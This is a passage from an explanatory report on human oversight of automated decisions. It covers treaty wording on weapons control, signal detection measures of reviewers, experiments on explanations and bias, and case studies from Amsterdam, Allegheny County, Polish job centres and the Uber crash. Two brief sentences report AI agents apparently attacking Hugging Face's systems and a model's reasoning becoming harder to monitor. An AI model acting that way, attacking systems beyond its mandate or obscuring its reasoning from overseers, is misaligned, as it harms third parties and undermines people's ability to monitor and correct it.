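Human Rights Watch considers how a text characterises human control more important than which term it uses. The desert example supports this. If the commander must limit the weapon to tanks, half an hour and three attacks, her duties are the same whether the text calls this "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", but they change if the limits become optional, even if the term stays the same. The United States reasoned similarly when it asked for specific measures instead of a general phrase, although it has opposed making new measures binding.

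The term matters more in cases that the list does not cover. Suppose an army deploys fifty weapons that divide the targets among themselves, and each stays within its own limits. No measure on the December list deals expressly with how they coordinate. A general requirement of control would oblige the commander to be able to anticipate and limit what the fifty do together, while "good faith human judgement and care" might require only that she had thought about it honestly. A general term also matters when another document borrows it, as the reported OpenAI contract does.

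Campaigners think the choice of term also affects accountability. The Stop Killer Robots coalition argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view of fair blame, but it is too strong as a claim about law, because a treaty could make a state liable for everything its weapons do, whether or not any person controlled them.

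For now, the duties depend more on whether the listed measures are mandatory than on the adjectives. In the September debate, the ICRC insisted that every listed measure is necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada said that the measures depend on context, are not existing obligations, and do not all have to be applied together. A commander whose weapon has a strict time limit but no way to deactivate or disable itself has failed to meet a requirement on the ICRC's view, but may have done enough on Canada's. The expert group has until 2028 to decide between the two positions.

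## Experiments on explanation, human review and fairness

Laws on oversight and the draft texts on weapons both assume that a trained person can recognise when a system has gone wrong. Experimenters can test this because they know which outputs are wrong and can count how many a reviewer catches. That count alone doesn't show that the reviewer can recognise errors, since a reviewer who rejected every output would catch all the wrong ones.

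### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker have applied to human oversight. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong outputs she objects to, from her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she objects to.

The theory supposes that every flag the caseworker opens gives her some degree of suspicion that the model is mistaken. Wrong flags make her more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a fraudulent claim can look tidy and an honest family's papers can look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. If her suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of flag, her sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

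d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she objects to wrong and correct flags equally often, so her objections don't indicate which flags are wrong.

Suppose she objects to 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The office then adds an explanation to every flag, and she objects to 80% of the wrong flags and 24% of the correct ones. She now catches a third more errors, but her d′ is 0.84 + 0.71, still about 1.5, so she is objecting more often without being any better at telling wrong flags from correct ones.

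Her threshold has changed. Its usual measure, *c*, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It falls from 0.51, which indicates reluctance to object, to −0.07, which is close to neutral.

The table applies these rates, and two others, to 1,000 flags of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | d′ | Claims misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 | 0 | none | 100 |
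| Starting point | 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 130 |
| Lower threshold | 80 | 216 | 1.5 | 236 |
| Higher threshold | 41 | 36 | 1.5 | 95 |
| Higher sensitivity | 80 | 90 | 2.1 | 110 |

With the lower threshold, the caseworker spares 20 more honest families but lets through 126 more claims that deserved an investigation. The lower threshold is better only if wrongly stopping a family's income is more than six times as bad as missing one of those claims, which a council might well believe. Even the reviewer with higher sensitivity misjudges more claims than an office that accepts every flag, because correct flags outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

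This matters when interpreting experiments, because many report only the share of correct decisions. Experimenters have good reason to make many of the outputs wrong, since participants would otherwise see too few errors to show how well they catch them. If half the outputs were wrong, the move to a lower threshold would raise the share of correct decisions from 75% to 78%, and the explanations would look mildly helpful. In the office, the same change would lower the share from 87% to 76%. Sensitivity carries over better between settings, but not perfectly, because people may pay less attention when errors are rare.

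### Explanations and the detection of errors

The usual baseline is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. According to MIT Sloan, it statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

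On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, so they fell short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. Working together helped where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between studies. The combination often fell short on decision tasks, which make up most of an overseer's work, and showed more promise on creative tasks.

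In the most informative follow-up, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues question how the experiments were designed. They went back to all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. A typical study had one session with a median of 30 decisions, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

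Berger and colleagues measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. A negative value means that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Their estimates, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right), were:

| Conditions | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
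|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) among results with explanations, but made no clear difference among results without them.

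This pattern may arise because people who learn how cases turn out can learn which explanations to discount. Suppose the model's explanations often include a recent change of address, and the caseworker later learns that most of those claims were honest. She can then give that explanation less weight. If she never learns the outcomes, the same explanation may make the flag more convincing to her. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

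The evidence for gains with feedback is thin, because it rests on 24 results and the interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the effects held in all 12 models. They still call the result correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. The evidence for losses without feedback is stronger, because its interval excludes zero. But it doesn't show that explanations caused the losses, since people without explanations might have done just as badly on the same tasks.

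Some experiments did find that explanations help. Berger and colleagues cite one in which Tobias Rieger and colleagues improved people's performance in a dynamic control task by explaining the AI's weaknesses. That kind of explanation shows an overseer where to look, which an explanation of why the model flagged one claim may not do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites work showing that contrastive explanations, which compare one answer with another, could improve people's own decision-making skills when they addressed likely misconceptions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) cites a finding that explanations can reduce overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong outputs.

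Such successes may occur because an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch. If the explanation is an undeclared bank account, the caseworker can look for the account, but if it is that 14 factors together raised the risk score, she has nothing in particular to check.

Other measures change how people work without changing the explanation. Studies cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance. Sterz and colleagues report that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. They also point to cases in which operators caught an automated system's errors, and they judge the research on human oversight to be mixed overall.

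Another objection, which Berger and colleagues cite from Jessica Hullman and others, is that many studies gave participants too little information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer. In signal detection terms, the available evidence limits a reviewer's d′ however well she reasons. If a false payslip looks exactly like a real one and the caseworker is not allowed to phone the employer, no explanation of the model will help her tell them apart. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat successful error detection as dependent on both how detectable the errors are and the overseer's ability.

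Feedback is also harder to provide in an office than in a laboratory. When the caseworker confirms a flag, an investigation follows and she may eventually learn whether the family was honest, but when she dismisses one, the payment continues and nobody investigates. She can therefore discover that she wrongly confirmed a flag, but never that she wrongly dismissed one. Learning from this one-sided evidence, she may gradually dismiss flags more readily and let more fraud through, without getting any better at telling fraudulent families from honest ones. The office could correct for this by investigating a random sample of the flags she dismisses, though some honest families would then be investigated to train her.

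### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The largest direct test of whether human review reduces discrimination is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. This sample is one of the study's main strengths, because most participants in such research are not professionals.

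To get applicants whose performance it knew, the team first had 528 members of the public do two tasks in February 2023. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which a lender gave them 100 units of experimental money, an investment turned this into 300, and they chose how much to send back. The professionals then each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, trying to hire people who would do many sums or lend to people who would repay a lot. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

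A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI and a third from a "generic" one. The fair AI used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Participants with the generic AI could see this bias. They read that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and they saw how much weight it gave to each characteristic. The screen also rated each applicant's characteristics with plus and minus signs. In the published example, "Female" has two minus signs beside it.

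Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The table compares the average results of their choices with what they would have got by always following the advice. The banking figures are units repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are correct sums.

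| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: actual choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Banking: following the advice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: actual choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: following the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

With or without an AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. The benefit of following the advice may be overstated, because the team trained its models on data from the same 528 people and did not keep back a separate group for testing, which it acknowledges could make the models look better than they are. Even so, the participants largely ignored the explained recommendations, so these could not have improved their choices by much.

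### What happened to the bias

Without an AI, participants tended to choose women over men, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper by the same team, reports that the generic AI turned the bias against men into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in the full report instead describes gender discrimination as lower with either AI, because each counteracted the initial preference for women, and finds the reversal among male participants. In both accounts the generic AI moved choices towards men, but only the conference paper supports the conclusion that it made the overall result unfair to women.

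The result for nationality is clearer. With the generic AI, participants were less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not remove German participants' bias against Italians.

Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. This counts against a worry the team took from earlier research, that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's accurate assessments to discriminate more precisely.

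EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Commission that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is right, since the generic AI's bias affected the professionals' choices. But the experiment did not include an AI that decided alone, which is the comparison needed to tell whether review reduces discrimination. Such an AI would have passed on its strong bias towards men in full. The professionals weakened that bias simply because they ignored nearly half of the AI's recommendations.

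They diluted the fair AI's advice just as much. If their task was to resist the discriminatory system and accept the fair one, their sensitivity was about zero, because they objected to both at the same rate. This comparison is rough, because many of the generic AI's recommendations would have been the same if it had ignored gender. Still, it suggests that indiscriminate scepticism, which the conference paper calls algorithm aversion, can make a biased system's results less biased without anyone recognising the bias.

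The team had told the professionals about the problem, so their pay is a likelier explanation for their choices than ignorance. They earned more by choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic AI was the better guide to performance. They earned nothing extra for being fair. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and a good deal of knowledge, but the experiment gave them little reason to form fitting intentions.

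Follow-up interviews with 13 participants support this explanation, though the group was small and made up of volunteers. They saw their role as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. A recruiter told only that she provides "human oversight" could reasonably think her job is to find the best performer.

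No direct replication with professionals seems to have followed. A trade-press article, Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026), reports a far higher rate of compliance than the Joint Research Centre found. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), on gender bias in recruiting, cites the study *No Thoughts Just AI*, which found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions. These results make it hard to treat the 55% as typical. The rate probably depends on how the advice looks, how hard the choice is and whether the participants have strong views.

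To judge whether reviewers noticed bias, one has to compare how often they followed biased recommendations with how often the same people followed unbiased ones. The first rate alone is not enough, whether it is 90% or 55%. If reviewers followed 90% of both kinds, they were not telling them apart. If they followed 90% of the biased recommendations and 99% of the unbiased ones, they were noticing something, but not nearly enough.

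Fairness is also harder than accuracy to measure in this way, because someone has to decide which outputs count as wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer at the organisation that uses a hiring system would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the provider aims for equal error rates across groups and the overseer thinks each group should have the same share of interviews, she will object to outputs that the provider considers correct. Her objections would count as hits under her definition of fairness and as false alarms under the provider's. The paper concludes that this makes it difficult to prove legally that automation bias influenced a reviewer's decision.

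### Trust without accuracy

An explanation can change how much people trust a system without making them better at judging it. In signal detection terms, the reviewer has a higher threshold for dismissing a flag but the same d′. In the first table, the reviewer with the higher threshold dismisses 41 wrong flags instead of 60. She also dismisses far fewer correct flags, so the office misjudges 95 claims instead of 130. A manager who looked only at total errors would call the explanation a success, although 19 more honest families would lose their income.

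Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with an AI system's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to judge whether reliance was appropriate, they must compare people's decisions with the right answers.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the 951 participants who worked with an AI rated its fairness and accuracy, how well they understood it and how much they had relied on it. Participants with the fair AI and those with the generic AI gave similar ratings, even for fairness, although they had read which kind they had. People who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this partly to participants' limited insight into their own decisions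 and partly to a wish to give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

All the participants who used an AI saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations changed their trust. It does show that an organisation could learn very little by asking its staff whether they rely on a system too much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar warning that people who evaluate explainable AI can be misled by subjective measures and by "proxy tasks", such as asking people to predict what a model will do. For example, a caseworker could learn to predict a model's flags without knowing which of them are wrong.

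In other experiments, people judged an AI to be fairer when its gender bias matched their own, and overrode its advice less often when they thought it fair. The Joint Research Centre found no such link between perceived fairness and behaviour. The difference may come from the tasks or from how each team presented its AI, but there are too few comparable studies to tell. If the link holds in offices, it is worrying for oversight, because reviewers who shared a model's bias would be the least likely to object to it.

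Even a reviewer who reads explanations critically needs them to be accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which suggests that overseers of the most capable systems may learn less from the systems' reasoning in future.

This evidence indicates that explanations can raise or lower a reviewer's willingness to object without improving her judgement, and that questionnaires will not detect this. It does not show how often this happens, because few of the studies report hits and false alarms separately.

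### What short experiments leave out

Thirty decisions are too few to measure one person's sensitivity well. If six of the 30 outputs are wrong, catching four instead of three raises a participant's hit rate from 50% to 67% and d′ by about 0.4, a difference that could easily be luck. Researchers address this by averaging over many participants, but an office can't do that when it wants to know how good one of its own caseworkers is.

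It is harder to tell whether short experiments make human review look worse or better than it is in practice. They may make it look worse because participants are often untrained, have no chance to learn how the system behaves and bear no responsibility for the outcome. Berger and colleagues note that an earlier survey of 124 studies on human-AI decisions found only six with feedback on outcomes. But the experiments may also make review look better, because participants know they are being studied and don't face long queues, impatient managers or years of working with a reliable model, which can lead people to stop checking. For example, a caseworker in her third year might be much better than a novice at spotting a false payslip but much less inclined to look for one.

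Experimenters need known right answers to count errors, so they choose tasks that have them, such as sums or images with verified labels. Many decisions that people most want a human to make have no known right answer. For example, whether a claimant's irregular income excuses a late declaration may depend on how a tribunal interprets the rules. Experimenters cannot score a caseworker's answer without first choosing an interpretation, so the research provides much more evidence about catching mistakes than about exercising judgement.

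Some researchers have begun to test working experts on realistic material. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as a person's or an AI's and whether it was too harsh or too lenient, then measured how the experts revised it. Because everything else was the same, any difference in revisions between the two labels must come from what the experts believed about the source. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers complains that whether oversight works in education "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

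This design isolates the effect of a label well, but it concentrates on wrong scores. An expert who revises every score will correct the wrong ones but also spoil the right ones. Adding correct scores to the experiment would show whether an AI label makes experts less able to tell wrong scores from right ones or only less willing to object. More practice with known errors might help with the first problem, whereas the second might need only a clear instruction about which mistakes matter more.

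A council could run the missing experiment on feedback by planting invented claims, some flagged correctly and some wrongly, in its caseworkers' queues. Half of the caseworkers, chosen at random, would see explanations. Half of those with explanations and half of those without would learn afterwards which flags on the invented claims were wrong. After some months, the council could compare the hits and false alarms of the four groups. It would have to decide beforehand how many correct flags it would accept caseworkers rejecting for each wrong flag they caught.

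## Records of human review in deployed systems

Few public bodies have run controlled experiments on their own reviewers, but some have left records of what reviewers did. Amsterdam's case most closely resembles the invented benefits office. The city built a model to flag suspicious welfare applications and followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to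 send fewer people to the investigators and to be right more often. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model, and the city ran tests for the journalists on data it could not legally share.

Smart Check was designed to be explainable. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up separate contributions from an applicant's characteristics, so staff can see which ones raised the score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

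The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes how people reviewed the model's flags in three steps. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. The city planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias, and described the arrangement as "meaningful human intervention".

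The second and third of these people could keep an honest applicant from losing benefits, but only the first could spare that applicant an investigation, which was the harm the city's fairness tests measured. Neither the register nor the journalists report how often the first employee dismissed a flag, so it is unclear whether this step, the most important of the three, had any effect.

### Testing the model and the caseworkers

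Amsterdam tested its model for bias much more thoroughly than some other cities have. Rotterdam, which had a similar system, told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The table gives four measures for Amsterdam's first model, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

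| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. On the third, which counts only people who had done nothing to deserve investigation, it was 70% more likely. On the fourth, Dutch applicants fared worse, since flags on them were more often mistaken.

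The measures disagree because the two groups differed in the share of applications that staff judged worth investigating. Going by the table, this was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The city admitted that these judgements were open to subjective interpretation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the flags counted as correct in the table were wrong, and the model was less fair than any of the four measures suggests.

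The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who instead more often sent women and Dutch nationals for needless investigation.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, the team gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This almost removed the gap in wrong flags between the two groups. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew.

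The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The team dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Bias tests could not answer this objection because it was about whether to use such a model at all.

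### The pilot

The city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with no caseworkers' judgements to compare it with. The register fits the Lighthouse Reports account better, because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them.

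The model sent more people for investigation than the old process had, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved it. The increase probably occurred because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The score at which the model flagged someone was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, though it would have been easy to raise.

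The change in its bias was harder to explain. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Some of the gap between women and men could be chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would be about 98 of 800, and chance can easily produce a difference of 18. If the model made many more mistakes than that, chance would be a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing and conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

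In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the Smart Check pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm to be heavily biased. So a senior politician answered for the result in public, and nobody blamed the employees who had checked the flags. The council had less say over the pilot's start than over its end, because its members had learned of the project only in March 2023. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

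Supporters of responsible AI can fairly claim this as a success, since the city tested its model, found that it failed and withdrew it. The city could tell that the model had failed because it had set targets for it: fewer investigations, more of them justified, and an even spread of wrong flags. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, says that it used every responsible-AI tool and still went on with a fundamentally bad idea.

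The decision to stop also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had been biased against in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

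### A hotline with wrong scores

A technical fault in Pennsylvania produced better evidence on whether reviewers can recognise a machine's mistakes. Staff at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on predictions of whether the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal was in the top bands, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

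For a time, the software wrongly read some of the families' records as zero, so some scores were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. The accident is valuable because an ethics board would probably not approve an experiment that gave hotline workers false scores about real children.

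Staff investigated only 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, overriding the label on the other 34%. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct labels. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people distinguish two categories, here mistaken and correct labels. The staff's d′ was at least 0.2, which is a low minimum.

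Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been sound. Workers may have done better with low scores than with high ones because they have more to fear from overlooking a child in danger than from ordering a needless visit.

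The three researchers' follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), uses "misestimated" in its subtitle to describe the scores, where the first paper used "erroneous". The newer word is more accurate because a miscalculated score is not always wrong about the child, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor reason to investigate.

The hotline gave its staff no explanation of the scores. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a display of the model's inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have led them not to open the records. Without one, the workers corrected many individual cases, but the fault was discovered only some time after the launch.

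Overrides did not noticeably widen the differences between groups. After the launch, staff investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about White children, and among the highest-risk reports the investigation rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Courts have had worse results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges more often overrode low and moderate risk scores when the defendant was Black, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. They also cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

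At the hotline, a worker and a supervisor were both answerable for every override of a mandatory label. The county itself disclosed the fault, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say organisations rarely do.

### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, some from registration and the rest from an interview. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes them as formally excluded from most employment programmes.

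Clerks could overrule the computer's choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

Accuracy probably doesn't explain why clerks changed so few profiles. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Given such a poor opinion of the system, clerks are unlikely to have agreed with 99% of its results.

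The unemployed had no right to know how the software had scored them, to challenge the profile or to ask for human intervention. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests and published them. The publication let people understand their profiles and let some of them game the interview.

People far senior to the clerks were responsible for the system. A study by Joanna Mazur and her co-authors found differences between the algorithm and the law it was supposed to carry out, and attributed them to political decisions. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The ruling was about who makes the rules, so it did not settle whether any particular person had received the wrong profile. The government then decided to abolish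 profiling by December 2019.

### Why the override rates differed

American hotline workers overrode a mandatory label about 34 times as often as Polish clerks changed a profile. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the Polish figure covers every profile and the American one covers only the highest-risk reports, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

The Polish clerks formally had more authority than the hotline workers, because a clerk could reject a profile herself, while a hotline worker had to persuade a supervisor. But asking for approval may have protected the worker, because the supervisor then shared responsibility for the decision. A clerk who rejected a profile bore that responsibility alone, and she could avoid the risk entirely by accepting the result. Sterz and colleagues would probably say that she kept her causal power but lost some of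 the motivation to use it.

Information may explain less than it first appears to, because the clerk had just interviewed the unemployed person and so also knew things that the software did not. But she needed time to use that knowledge, and the hotline's staff had time to look through a family's records. Both groups had previously worked without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this experience helped the hotline workers read the raw data, but Polish staff, who had chosen for themselves whom to help before 2014, still made few overrides.

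*How context matters* (2025), an article on oversight in welfare administration, points out that research on overseers has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. The Polish clerks, however, had no time to read a file and good reason to fear their managers, so training them to resist automation bias would have achieved little. An office that finds its staff never override a system should check their caseload before arranging training.

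### The Uber driver and the moral crumple zone

Polish clerks feared being blamed for stepping in, whereas Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver in the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, was blamed for not stepping in. She was on the loop, alone in a self-driving car with a working brake pedal and steering wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone and included her inattention in the probable cause of the crash.

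The board also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing, as Herzberg did. Uber had switched off the carmaker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and it had earlier stopped putting a second employee in each car. The board criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors nevertheless decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

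The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish drew the idea from earlier accidents, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which the pilots received much of the blame. A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because somebody does take the blame, and takes more of it than their control over events justifies.

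Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could have braked, she knew that watching the road was her job, and few people would say she deserved no blame. But her employer, Uber, had given her a task during which almost anyone's mind would wander, as Sterz and colleagues note of similar jobs. Uber decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and how closely to supervise them, while the criminal case dealt only with the one decision that Vasquez made.

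Having real power to intervene is not enough to make it fair to blame the caseworker in the benefits office. Unlike the powerless overseers who worry Gaube and colleagues, Vasquez had the means to prevent harm, but she lacked working conditions in which an ordinary person would reliably use those means.

The people able to intervene sometimes don't know there is anything to stop. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI says it found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

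### What would have happened without review

These records show what people did with a system's output, but not what would have happened without human review. If the Allegheny hotline had investigated every report with a mandatory label, it would have visited the families behind the 43% of mistaken labels that staff overrode. Some of those visits would have been needless, and some might have found a child in danger. The county usually cannot know which, because it did not investigate those reports.

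Systems might also have been built or used differently without reviewers. A county that relied on scores alone might have checked its data more carefully and found the fault sooner. In Poland, removing the clerks' power to object would have changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, but parliament might have refused to let software make the decision alone. If so, as Green would argue, the main effect of the clerks' review was to make profiling acceptable.

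These cases are also not a representative sample. Allegheny County disclosed its own mistake and Amsterdam gave journalists its models when they asked, so both were probably more careful than most public bodies. Poland's system became known through lawsuits and audits, and the Uber crash became known because someone died. Studies are unlikely to include an office where review works or fails without attracting attention.

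Amsterdam came closest to having a proper comparison, because it had tested its caseworkers by the same standard as its model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could no longer compare the two once the model took over the screening. It could have kept comparing them by having the model and a caseworker screen every application separately, then sending whatever either picked to investigators who did not know which had picked it. Some honest applicants would have faced an investigation for the sake of the test, and applications that neither picked would still have gone unchecked. But when Groot Wassink gave up the model and went back to caseworkers, he would have known whether they were any fairer.
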